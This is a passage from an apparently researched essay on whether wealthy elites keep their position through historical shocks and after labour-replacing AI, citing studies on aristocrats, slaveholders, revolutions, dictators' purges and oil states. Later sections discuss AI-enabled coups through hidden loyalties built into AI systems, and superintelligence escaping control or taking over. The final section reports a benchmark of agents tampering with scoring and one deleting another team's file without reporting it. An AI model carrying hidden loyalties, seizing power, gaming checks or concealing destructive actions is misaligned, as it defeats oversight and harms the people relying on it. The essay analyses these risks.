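The decline was much faster. Farming produced about a third of Britain's national income in 1801 and about 6 per cent in 1901. From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought in cheap American grain, which cut the price of wheat by more than half and so lowered farm rents. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 per cent, and had raised the top rate to 80 per cent by 1949. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911.

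The families' property lasted better than their position. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still owned about 30 per cent of England, but farming now accounts for less than 1 per cent of British output. Matthew Bond and Julien Morton studied probate records from 1858 to 2018 and put the average recent fortune of people with hereditary titles at more than £16 million. The Duke of Westminster, the head of the Grosvenor family, has nearly £10 billion.

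Millidge's economic explanation fits this history fairly well, since landowners kept much of their land while newer kinds of capital outgrew it. But taxes and votes also contributed a lot to their decline. The people who gained the vote between 1867 and 1918 worked in mines and factories that the country couldn't do without. A population that no longer worked might find it much harder to impose an 80 per cent tax.

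Today's dukes are also a misleading sample. England had 168 peers in 1707, but the class that lived on land rents was far larger, and a family that sold its last farm in 1890 is missing from lists of rich aristocrats. Swedish records give a fuller picture because they include poor nobles. Erik Bengtsson and colleagues studied inventories of what nobles owned when they died, using more than 200 from each of four years between 1750 and 1900. In 1750 nobles were 0.5 per cent of the population and held 29 per cent of private wealth, so the average noble was about 60 times as rich as the average Swede. By 1900 their share of wealth had fallen to about 5 per cent. Some great landowners still had enormous fortunes, but a large minority of nobles were no richer than the average person.

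Millidge thinks it is probably better to be a minor heir with a country house today than a powerful lord several centuries ago. Queen Anne, who died in 1714, had 17 pregnancies, and none of her children reached adulthood. Aristocrats who mainly wanted long, comfortable lives for themselves or their descendants gained more from industrialisation than they lost. But the doctors and drug companies behind those gains were working for millions of ordinary patients as well as for lords.

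### Family names over the centuries

Several economists have used surnames to measure how long an advantage lasts. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared Florentine tax records from 1427 and 2011. The 1427 survey recorded the occupations and assets of about 10,000 households. Barone and Mocetti calculated what people with each surname typically earned and owned in 1427, then checked whether people with the same surname were still ahead nearly six centuries later. About 800 surnames appeared in both sets of records, shared by some 52,000 taxpayers in 2011.

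Earnings had an elasticity of about 0.04, so if one family earned twice as much as another in 1427, its namesakes in 2011 earned about 3 per cent more. People whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of earnings earned 5 per cent more than people whose ancestors were at the 10th. The same comparison for real estate wealth gives a gap of 12 per cent. To check that the link wasn't due to chance, Barone and Mocetti reassigned the surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the random versions gave an equally strong link.

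Remarkably, some trace of the advantage survived plague, invasion, the fall of the republic and the unification of Italy. If parents passed on half of their advantage, as conventional studies of fathers and sons often suggest, only about a millionth would be left after 20 generations. For 4 per cent to remain, each generation must have kept about 85 per cent of the previous generation's advantage. But with average earnings of about €24,000, the surviving gap of 5 per cent is worth roughly €1,200 a year, which would not satisfy a shareholder hoping to found a dynasty that rules for ever.

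The pattern in England is similar. For *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, Clark and Cummins (2015) collected the value of the estates left by 18,869 people with rare surnames. They couldn't reliably link every child to a parent, so they treated everyone with the same rare surname as one family. They found that about 43 to 50 per cent of a wealth advantage passed down when they compared individual fathers and children, and 70 to 75 per cent when they compared whole surnames. They attribute the difference to luck. Accidents such as a bad investment can hide a family's underlying position when looking at one person's estate, but they cancel out when many relatives are averaged.

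At that rate, a family that typically left 100 times the average estate would still leave two or three times the average after five generations. Its descendants would be comfortable but no longer elite. Barone and Mocetti report that some economists dispute the higher figure. These critics think that studies of surnames chosen because they were rich or poor measure how quickly distinct groups converge, which can be much slower than the mobility of ordinary families.

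University records bear most directly on Millidge's example. In *Surnames and social mobility in England, 1170–2012*, Clark and Cummins (2014) compared how common certain surnames were at Oxford and Cambridge with how common they were in the population. The surnames of thirteenth-century landowners whose estates royal officials had investigated were once 30 times as common at the universities as in the country. Surnames associated with high medieval status drifted back towards the average, but no faster between 1760 and 1860 than before, so new industries and new fortunes apparently didn't make old families fall more quickly.

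This doesn't refute Millidge, because a place at Oxford measures education, not wealth. A landowner's son could attend while a cotton manufacturer became richer than the landowner. Old families could keep their usual advantage over the average person and still own a shrinking share of a country that newcomers were transforming.

### Slaveholders after the American Civil War

Unlike a slow decline, emancipation gave American slaveholders almost no time to adjust. In 1860 enslaved people made up about half of all wealth in the South, although only 21 per cent of white households owned any. The government paid no compensation outside Washington, D.C. By 1870 the wealth of white Southern households had fallen by 38 per cent at the median and by 75 per cent at the 90th percentile.

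In *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (2021), Ager, Boustan and Eriksson used census records to see whether the loss lasted. They traced household heads from 1860 to 1870, their sons to 1900 and their grandsons to 1940. They compared families that had been equally rich before the war but had held different shares of their wealth in slaves. For most families, they inferred slaveholding from the surname, since some surnames were much more common among slaveholders in a particular county.

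Among men near the top of the wealth distribution, those with slaveholders' surnames had about 15 per cent less wealth in 1870 than neighbours who had been equally rich before the Civil War. Because such a surname made a man only about 40 percentage points more likely to have owned slaves, Ager and colleagues estimated in a 2019 draft that actual slaveholders had about 38 per cent less than equally rich men who had owned none. The slaveholders' sons had almost caught up by 1900. The draft reported that the grandsons had overtaken comparable men in schooling and occupation by 1940, but the published version reports only that they had drawn level.

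"Caught up" here means caught up with other rich white Southerners, who had also lost a great deal when land prices fell. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, sons still bore about a quarter of their fathers' losses in 1900, and grandsons about a tenth in 1940. The 1900 census didn't record wealth, so Ager and colleagues estimated it from each man's occupation and where he lived. A planter's son who farmed in a prosperous county would count as recovered even if he was deep in debt.

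The Civil War did not ruin the Southern planters, although an older generation of historians thought it had destroyed them. C. Vann Woodward cited a 1921 study of 254 Southern industrialists, which concluded that about 80 per cent had parents who owned no slaves. But about 79 per cent of white families had owned none, so slaveholders' sons were roughly as common among the industrialists as in the white population generally. This was still a large fall for a class that had owned much of the region's wealth.

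Most planters kept their land after the Civil War. Congress discussed giving the estates of former Confederates to the people they had enslaved, but the chance had passed by 1866. Land was worth little without people to work it, and freed people refused to return to gang labour, so landowners had to offer them shares of the crop. Landowners also lobbied for vagrancy laws that restricted where black workers could go, and used the Ku Klux Klan to terrorise them. The elite's recovery therefore depended partly on regaining power over other people's labour.

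Family connections also helped. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry daughters of other slaveholding families, usually ones that had lost less in the war than their own. In North Carolina, more than 60 per cent of the owners of new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. Edward Copelan, whose family in Georgia lost its slaves and much of its money, took a job as a clerk and later grew rich as a merchant. Ager and colleagues think networks like these explain the recovery better than inherited business talent does, but they could not isolate the cause.

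### Revolutions in China and Russia

The Chinese Communists also took landlords' land. Their reform, largely complete by 1953, gave poor peasants more than 40 per cent of the country's farmland, and officials and crowds killed a very large number of landlords. During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the government suspended university entrance examinations for a decade and stigmatized whole families for having a landlord grandfather.

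In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues used archives and modern census and survey data to trace these families. The revolutions made people economically similar for a time, but the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 per cent more than other people of their generation and have spent over 11 per cent longer in education. Alesina and colleagues found signs that families had passed on knowledge and attitudes, such as a stronger belief in hard work, and that ties among relatives had survived. The grandchildren's advantage is modest, and the families did not regain their estates or the local power that went with them. Senior Party officials and, later, new entrepreneurs rose to the top of Chinese society.

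Chinese families had survived an earlier collapse of this kind, when the Ming dynasty fell in 1644 amid rebellion and invasion. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that elite families kept their standing afterwards, while the most devastated regions suffered lasting harm. Families more exposed to the destruction turned more strongly to civil service careers, which people entered by examination. The new Qing rulers needed officials, and these families knew how to train them.

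Russia's nobles fared far worse. Millidge observes that aristocrats have kept most control in countries that failed to industrialise fully, and that more industrial rivals then outcompeted those countries. Imperial Russia fits this description. Its nobles still supplied most of the senior officials and army officers in the late nineteenth century, but they sold about half their land between the end of serfdom in 1861 and the First World War. In November 1917, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land without compensation. Civil war, execution and emigration removed much of the nobility within a few years.

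Russian nobles who stayed after the revolution became "former people", a label the Soviet state also applied to tsarist officers, merchants and priests. Many lost access to good jobs and university places, and couldn't vote until 1936. In early 1935 the secret police expelled more than 11,000 former people and their relatives from Leningrad. The political scientist Tomila Lankina has shown that members of many educated pre-revolutionary families, noble and otherwise, still became Soviet doctors, teachers and engineers, because the state couldn't industrialise without them. But their families' fortunes were lost for good. Russia never offered its old landowners anything like the Czech government's return of castles to the Lobkowicz family in the 1990s.

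Southern planters kept their land, soon regained political power and lived among voters who shared their racial interests. Russian nobles lost their land, legal status and physical safety within a few months. A tax or a stock-market crash leaves a family with much more to rebuild from than those nobles had.

### Which ways back would still be open

In nearly all these cases, families recovered partly because people would pay for their work. A ruined planter's son could become a clerk, and a landlord's granddaughter an engineer. Labour-replacing AI would end this means of recovery, even for an heiress with an excellent education.

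Coercing workers would be equally useless. But a landowner in Georgia had to bargain with workers who could leave, and some of what he lost went to them. An elite that owned obedient machines would not have to bargain with them, so it would have no such losses.

Elites who lost their wealth might still regain some by marrying richer humans. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt and received $2.5 million in railway stock, which helped to rescue his palace. But an impoverished duke could not marry into the new fortunes if they belonged to AI agents, as Millidge expects. Marriage would not help either if every human owner lost control at once, because there would be no richer families to marry into.

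The future value of connections is harder to judge. Southern families used them partly to find jobs for their sons, and those jobs would disappear after a Singularity. But connections also gave people access to credit and investments, and they would be just as useful if humans still decided who got shares in a private company or whose assets the state confiscated.

That leaves property, and the evidence that property alone keeps a family rich is mixed. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery. As Ager and colleagues recount, Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) followed the winners and found that the wealth did not pass down to their descendants. In Florence, however, the gap that survived in wealth was larger than the gap in earnings. A loyal AI might make a large modern fortune last longer by stopping heirs from squandering it.

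Full automation would also make property easier to keep because heirs would no longer need talent to manage it. But a family that lost its property would join the permanent underclass it had hoped to escape.

### Human challengers, and families that vanished

Other humans displaced all these elites. Manufacturers needed workers and customers, and revolutionaries needed doctors and engineers. Even when the new rulers hated the old ones, they wanted clean water, harvests and hospitals for themselves, so a dispossessed noble could also live in the world they built. No past elite lost power to something that could do without people, so the resilience of families in Florence or Georgia is not evidence of how an elite would fare if that happened.

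The studies also miss many of the losers, because a family that died out or fled abroad does not show up in their data as one that fell. Barone and Mocetti found living namesakes for slightly less than half of the surnames in the 1427 survey, partly because privacy rules hid any name with five or fewer taxpayers. They tested whether the missing families had been different and found little sign of it, but could not rule it out. Among the elite surnames that Clark and Cummins traced, the rarest ones' share of the English population fell by 39 per cent between 1880 and 2010, largely because richer families had fewer children. Ager and colleagues could match only about a fifth of household heads to a later census, and men who died in the war could not be matched at all.

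A family's recovery by the grandchildren's generation also does little for the person who suffered the loss. The planters were still far poorer in 1870, and the Chinese landlords who died in the early 1950s did not live to benefit from their grandchildren's degrees. British landowners had more than a century to sell farms and buy shares, but a Singularity might give its elite only a few years to adapt, within the lifetime of the people who now own the companies.

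Most families in these studies were merely prosperous. A household at the 95th percentile in 1860 was rich by local standards, but a few dozen company heads and rulers are in a very different position. The only evidence about people that prominent comes from individual histories. Bolshevik guards shot Nicholas II of Russia in a cellar in 1918, together with his wife and children. Wilhelm II of Germany fled to the Netherlands the same year, had dozens of railway wagons of furniture sent after him, and lived comfortably in a country house until he died in 1941. Puyi, the last emperor of China, spent nearly ten years in a Communist prison and then worked as a gardener in Beijing.

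## Whether a small group could seize power and share its gains

Nicholas II lost his throne in March 1917, after soldiers in Petrograd stopped firing on the crowds and joined them. Every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse an order. If engineers solved alignment and machines obeyed the people who controlled them, a ruler might not need to persuade any soldiers. Whoever controlled the machines would then win, at least for a time, and the rest of the elite would have to hope that the winner had some reason to share the gains.

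### How AI could replace accomplices

A coup normally needs a lot of people. Officers have to bring their troops with them, and officials have to keep the ministries running for the new government. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy.

The simplest way for a small group to seize power would be through the chain of command. As a government replaces soldiers and officials with AI, somebody has to decide whose orders the AI follows. If it obeys the head of state even when the orders are illegal, a president who has lost an election can tell it to keep him in office.

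The head of an AI company could instead build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Military robots might pass every inspection and work normally for years, then side with their maker when he tried to seize power. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, one with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to them.

A few insiders could also keep a much stronger system for themselves. It might do the work of a huge staff of planners, weapons designers and hackers, and its owners could use it to gain influence until nobody could stop them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a milder kind of pressure, in which companies whose AI everybody needs could cut off a firm or country they disliked, or quietly give it worse service, and the victim would find this hard to prove.

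To prevent this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to audit their AI systems for hidden loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier.

Very few of today's elite would be among the winners. A president with loyal robots, or a company head who secretly controlled the army, would not need the support of other elites. Even if 30 of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires carried out a successful coup, 99 per cent would be outside the group. The new rulers would decide what those billionaires' shares were worth, and a general whose troops had been replaced by machines would have nothing to bargain with. A typical billionaire therefore has good reason to oppose a coup, even one led by a friend.

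### Paying the people a ruler needs

Whether the winners would share their gains with anyone else depends partly on whom they still needed. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors built selectorate theory, a general theory of government, on this idea and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory uses the sizes of two groups, which *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* defines. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

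A leader who needs only a few supporters can buy them with money and privileges, but one who needs millions can't afford to bribe them all and does better to provide good public services. If the selectorate, the group from which a leader can draw supporters, is large, supporters are easy to replace. Each of them knows that a new leader might not choose her, so she will stay loyal for less.

In an invented example, a ruler has $1 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters from a pool of 2,000 candidates. A vaccination programme would cost $50 million a year and protect everyone in the country. Each supporter values that protection at $60,000 a year but would get only $50,000 if the ruler split the $50 million among them as cash. The programme gives them more value for the same money, so he funds it, and the public benefits even if he doesn't care about them.

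He also has to stop his supporters from deserting to a challenger. The challenger can promise to share out the whole of the remaining budget in his first year. After that he will choose his coalition afresh from the pool, and a deserter may not get a place. If W is the number of supporters a ruler needs, S the size of the pool, B the budget left after the programme, and δ the value today of a dollar next year, the smallest annual payment that keeps a supporter loyal is

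m = (1 − δ)B / [W(1 − δW/S)]

Suppose AI takes over most of the supporters' work, and the ruler needs only ten of them. The programme's $50 million would give each of the ten $5 million in cash, so he cancels the programme. With δ at 0.9, the results are as follows.

| | 1,000 supporters needed | 10 supporters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on vaccination | $50 million | Nothing |
| Payment to each of the ten | $173,000 | $10 million |
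| Payment to each of the other 990 | $173,000 | Nothing |
| Left for the ruler | $777 million | $900 million |

The public loses its vaccines. The other 990 supporters, who belonged to the elite until the machines arrived, lose the vaccines and their income. The ten do extremely well, but only because a challenger could still take power with their help, and a ruler who needed nobody could pay them nothing.

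They would do even better if no one could replace them. With a pool of exactly ten, the formula gives each of them $100 million and leaves the ruler with nothing. He therefore has a strong incentive to ensure that a machine or another person can do his last supporters' jobs, and they have just as strong an incentive to prevent it.

Real governments fit the theory in some ways. Autocrats stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders, according to an Independent Institute review of the 2003 book, even though democracies seem to give their citizens more peace and prosperity. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they rule, while private rewards make up a growing share of what they give. The size of the winning coalition had a larger effect than time in office. Still, if AI medicine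 kept a ruler healthy for centuries, even a slow decline in public goods and freedoms could continue for a long time.

The theory fits the fast-growing states of East Asia less well. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) compares these states with the theory's predictions. South Korea and Taiwan expanded schooling and grew rich under dictators who answered to few people. But those dictators had hostile neighbours and needed skilled workers for their export industries. A ruler with labour-replacing AI wouldn't need those workers, though he might still have hostile neighbours.

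### How dictators fall

The people closest to a dictator are his greatest danger. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and determined how 303 of them fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of the 303, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention brought down 16.

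Svolik argues that no court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and that either side may resort to violence. The allies' only real protection is the threat to replace him. A committee that meets regularly under fixed rules can help, because it lets everyone see whether he is keeping the bargain. A few dictators, including Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, have gained so much power that their allies could no longer threaten them. None of the three was overthrown by his inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army overthrew Saddam, and an uprising brought down Gaddafi.

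Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that personal dictatorship emerges when a ruler has an advantage that frees him from his allies' control. An obedient robot army would be a huge advantage of this kind. If such machines had stopped every insider coup, uprising and protest movement in Svolik's data, they would have prevented 267 of the 303 falls from power. That figure exaggerates how safe the rulers would have been, because assassins or foreign armies would have removed some of them later.

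### What happens to the inner circle

A dictator's allies have even more to fear from him than he has from them. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 countries between 1969 and 2003. They purged military or security chiefs in 320 of the 3,200 years of rule she covered. Sudduth found that dictators are more likely to purge when a coup is unlikely to succeed. Those who had taken power in a coup were especially likely to purge during their first few years, and their victims included men who had helped them.

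Her model explains why the officers accept being purged. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of overthrowing the dictator today and expect a 30 per cent chance next year. They will accept a purge that cuts next year's chance to 10 per cent, because they would do no better by attacking now. But if they expect to be weaker next year than they are today, they should attack at once. In the model, the dictator gives them exactly what they could expect to gain from a coup, which is their chance of success multiplied by the value of winning.

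AI could permanently weaken the officers. If they saw robots replacing their regiments, they would know that a coup would be harder next year than today. By Sudduth's reasoning, the ruler would be in most danger just before his machines were ready. After that, a coup would have almost no chance of success, and the officers would get almost none of the wealth.

People who help to found a dictatorship are more likely to be purged than those who join it later. In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) studied 572 members of the top ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships, including the Soviet Politburo. Dictators purged 32 per cent of the founding members but only 11 per cent of later ones. Half of the purged founders went to prison. Founders can pose a greater threat to a dictator because they often have followers of their own, and they know from experience which colleagues they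 can plot with.

In *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023), Goldring and Matthews studied 289 senior figures in 32 regimes that had begun with a coup. Among the soldiers and security chiefs, dictators purged 17 per cent of the main plotters and 3.5 per cent of the others. Plotters who have overthrown one leader may be willing to overthrow the next. An engineer who secretly made a country's robots obey someone new would also be in danger of being purged, because she would know how to do it again.

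Neither study used a random sample of regimes. Most inner-circle members in both escaped a purge, and many lived very well. But the dictators they served needed competent people to run the army and the state, and feared revenge, which gave the allies some protection. Francisco Macías Nguema, the first president of Equatorial Guinea, reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew Teodoro Obiang, afraid of being next, overthrew him in 1979 and had him shot. Macías could have continued the killings if machines had guarded him.

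On the other hand, dictators mostly purge people who threaten them, and a general without troops threatens nobody. A ruler who felt completely safe might let him keep his villa and his pension. The general would lose his influence but might live longer than he would have under Stalin. He would depend entirely on the ruler's mood, though, and if medicine had stopped ageing, he couldn't wait for the ruler to die of old age.

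The ruler might not be safe either. His own AI systems could have a hidden loyalty to someone else, which would allow a new kind of palace coup, and he might be unable to detect it. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong, an online forum, argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and that they couldn't easily use other humans to keep it under control. If the system was misaligned, it could take power from every human group, including the one that had used it.

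### Rivals, courts and foreign powers

A coup of this kind can succeed only if nobody else is strong enough to stop it, which may never happen because several companies and countries are building advanced AI. Like Cowen, Carvalho took DeepSeek as a sign that AI might spread widely, so that small organisations could one day run human-level systems on their own computers. No company could then gain power over others by withholding its system. But cheap AI would also give every existing dictator a loyal police force. Governments might also still restrict the strongest systems on security grounds.

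Law is an obstacle too, but only while people are willing to enforce it. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers held back, and members of parliament got inside and voted the decree down within hours. Machines that obeyed only the president wouldn't have held back. Developers could instead design machines to refuse unlawful orders, and whether to do so is one of the most important choices AI companies and governments have to make.

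Foreign powers could more easily stop a group from taking over the world than from taking over one country. Nuclear-armed states can threaten retaliation against an attack, and they might sabotage a rival's data centres if it was about to gain a permanent lead. But they would be very unlikely to risk nuclear war to restore constitutional government in the United States or China. A ruler who still had foreign rivals would also be under constant pressure to hand military decisions to machines, which is how Borretti expects human leaders to lose control.

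### Why a ruler might share anyway

In selectorate theory, leaders want only to stay in power and keep the money. Most people also care a little about others, and Laine's calculation suggests that in a much richer world this would be enough for a leader to share. If the budget in the example grew a thousandfold, the ruler could restore the vaccination programme for 0.005 per cent of the new budget. He would also gain very little from taking anyone's last dollar.

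Carvalho is less hopeful. Like Laine, he thinks elites treated people well partly because they needed their work. He adds that European elites also gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they feared unrest, and that AI could remove this reason too. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, offer some support for this. Using modern data, they find that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat to them, and tighten their rule when the threat comes from insiders. A leader with AI to watch the population and robots to police it might never have to fear the masses.

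In Carvalho's extreme case, rich families retreat into "palace households". A family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots that would build the family's houses, grow its food and make its clothes. Since the family would sell nothing, the state would have little to tax. He presents this catastrophe as unlikely. The families would probably be less independent than he suggests, because modern machines need parts and materials from all over the world. The families would still have to trade with one another and protect the mines and ports that supplied them.

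### What oil states do with their money

Drago and Laine compare an AI economy to oil states. These states are the best real-world test of whether a ruler would share the gains. Norway's fund now holds more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, but the Gulf monarchies are a better test because no election can remove their rulers.

Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, who make up only about a tenth of residents, get free schooling and health care, and many have comfortable government jobs. Foreigners do most of the work, often for low wages, and get no share of the oil money. The people who share in the wealth are therefore the ones whose work the country needs least. This is strong evidence against the idea that rulers always abandon people they don't need.

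This generosity comes partly from kinship and national feeling, and partly from fear of revolt. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion for housing, jobs and higher pay. Machines that could put down any revolt would remove that fear. Kinship and national feeling might survive, but they would favour the ruler's own people over the rest of humanity.

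Equatorial Guinea did far worse. Companies found large oil fields there in the 1990s, when Obiang had already been in power for more than a decade. Income per person became one of the highest in Africa, yet a 2006 survey found that about three-quarters of the population lived in poverty. In 2017 a French court convicted Obiang's son, the country's vice-president, of embezzling public money to pay for a life of luxury in Paris.

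Oil wealth doesn't guarantee safety for the rich. In November 2017 the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, locked up princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, including Alwaleed bin Talal, one of the richest men in the world. The government called it a campaign against corruption and said it recovered more than $100 billion, mostly through settlements. Ordinary Saudis kept their benefits, which suggests that a generous autocrat may be a greater danger to other billionaires than to the public.

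All these states still need foreign engineers, human soldiers and powerful allies, so a ruler with labour-replacing AI would be less constrained than any of their rulers. Even so, they show that countries with similar wealth can spend it on comfort for everyone or on mansions for a single family.

### A human ruler or an AI one

In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson argues that a human dictator could be worse than an AI that had escaped control, though most people would probably prefer the human. He says that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are much more patient, honest and selfless than people are. He acknowledges that future systems might be less nice, because training would focus more on getting profitable work done.

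Davidson also argues that it would be wrong to judge an AI or a human who seized power by the average AI or human. The AI would probably be one whose training had failed, and its aims might be completely alien. The human would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous.

Many LessWrong readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were unconvinced. One commented that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The comments also include a statistical argument for that conclusion. Human values vary within a fairly narrow range, whereas nobody knows what an advanced AI might want, so the worst AIs could be far worse than the worst people even if the average AI were kinder than the average person.

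Suppose, for illustration, that kindness follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only the least kind 5 per cent of each group would seize power, the average human usurper scores about −2.1 and the average AI usurper about −5.7. If the standard deviations were equal, the average AI usurper would be kinder than the human one. The dispute is therefore largely about how strange an AI's values could be, which the polite behaviour of today's models doesn't settle.

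A human dictator would probably want other people around and understand what they need, so extinction seems less likely under him than under an AI with alien aims. That gives most of humanity a strong reason to prefer him. The reason is weaker for a billionaire outside his circle, because he might target her for having once funded his opponents, while the AI would have no special reason to single her out.

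## What current AI systems show about obedience and exclusive access

A ruler or the head of an AI company gains from a superintelligence only if it does what they want, or at least has goals they can accept. To gain more than everyone else, they must also keep others from having one. Nobody can yet test either condition on a superintelligence, but researchers have measured how often today's models break rules, whose preferences they cater to, and how long the leading companies stay ahead.

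### A superintelligence that obeys nobody

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A training process creates a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in new situations. Training for success produces systems that act as if they want things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win, but their aims may differ from what the trainers intended. Similarly, evolution selected people for surviving and having children, but they ended up with other desires too, such as a craving for ice cream. A superintelligence with similarly skewed aims, they argue, would have little use for humans and could easily defeat them.

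If they are right, wealth would not protect anyone, because a machine that could defeat every army would have no reason to respect a billionaire's property.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare people just because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a machine that wanted all the Sun's light would give up only that fraction by leaving Earth its share. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault doesn't send that amount to whoever asks. But a superintelligence that devoted even a billionth of its resources to what people want could spare about twice the sunlight Earth receives, so the dispute is about whether training would make it care about people at all.

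In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) points out that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause, test a model and change it. He adds that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and uses biology laboratories to start a plague. Better security at the company and the laboratories would make both steps harder. Other AI systems could also watch for signs of a plot, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect those systems to side with one another rather than with people.

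Sable, the AI in the book's story, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and no takeover followed. This is only weak evidence against the book, since a system can be brilliant at mathematics without being able or inclined to fight humanity. The proof fits better with Kraus's complaint that the story leaves the rest of the world unchanged until Sable arrives.

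Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers can safely test only AIs too weak to kill everyone, and that methods that work on those AIs may fail on the first one strong enough to do it. A critic commenting on *Contra Collier on IABIED* answers that this argument requires a radical break between that AI and its predecessors. If abilities grow in small steps, each model is only a little stronger than one developers have already studied. Small steps don't remove the danger, though, because a takeover first becomes possible at one of them, and a system that had been waiting for the chance would have behaved well until then.

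In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives 1 to 40 per cent as an example of a risk of AI takeover that is high but not extremely high. He asks how anyone can be sure that all current safety work, including work that AI will help with, will be insufficient. His range is much more hopeful than the book, but even 1 per cent is far above the risk that, by Jones's method, a billionaire should accept for more consumption alone.

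### Owners who cannot keep up

Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, thinks that whoever built the first superintelligence would lose control of it even if engineers solved alignment. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he wrote that human-level general AI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it". He developed the argument later that year in *Control Inversion* (2025). The institute's newsletter, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), presented the paper as a correction to the belief that the first country or company to build superintelligence would gain unprecedented wealth and power. Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies racing to build such systems, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2025) that the paper points to some of the hardest parts of AI safety.

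Aguirre defines meaningful control of an AI system as the ability to understand what it is doing, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people would lose this control. People trying to control the system would be up against something faster and cleverer than they are. Even a perfectly aligned system would think too quickly and too deeply for anyone to supervise. And companies and countries racing each other would hand over decisions before they had proper safeguards.

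He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive whose company runs fifty times faster than she does. In one of her eight-hour days, the staff do ten weeks' work. By the time she has read a report, it is out of date, and she can only approve what has already happened.

Her position is bad if the staff have other aims. But if they want what she wants, they can stop and ask her about the few decisions that matter most, and she may end up with a better company than she could have run herself. People already do well in the care of surgeons and pilots whose work they can't check. Aguirre's second argument therefore shows that an owner would lose detailed control, which matters to someone who wants to rule, but it gives much less reason to think she would live badly. The dangers described in his other two arguments could also threaten her life, but the first argument assumes the system has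 aims of its own, and the third depends on whether rivals can agree to slow down.

Aguirre allows that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory, if engineers proved mathematically that their systems were safe and expanded the systems' abilities gradually. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now work.

### How often current models cheat

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, and a simple test of its obedience is whether it does the task or only appears to. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests 20 models for cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, with five repeats of every variant. An agent cheats if it tampers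 with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
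| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

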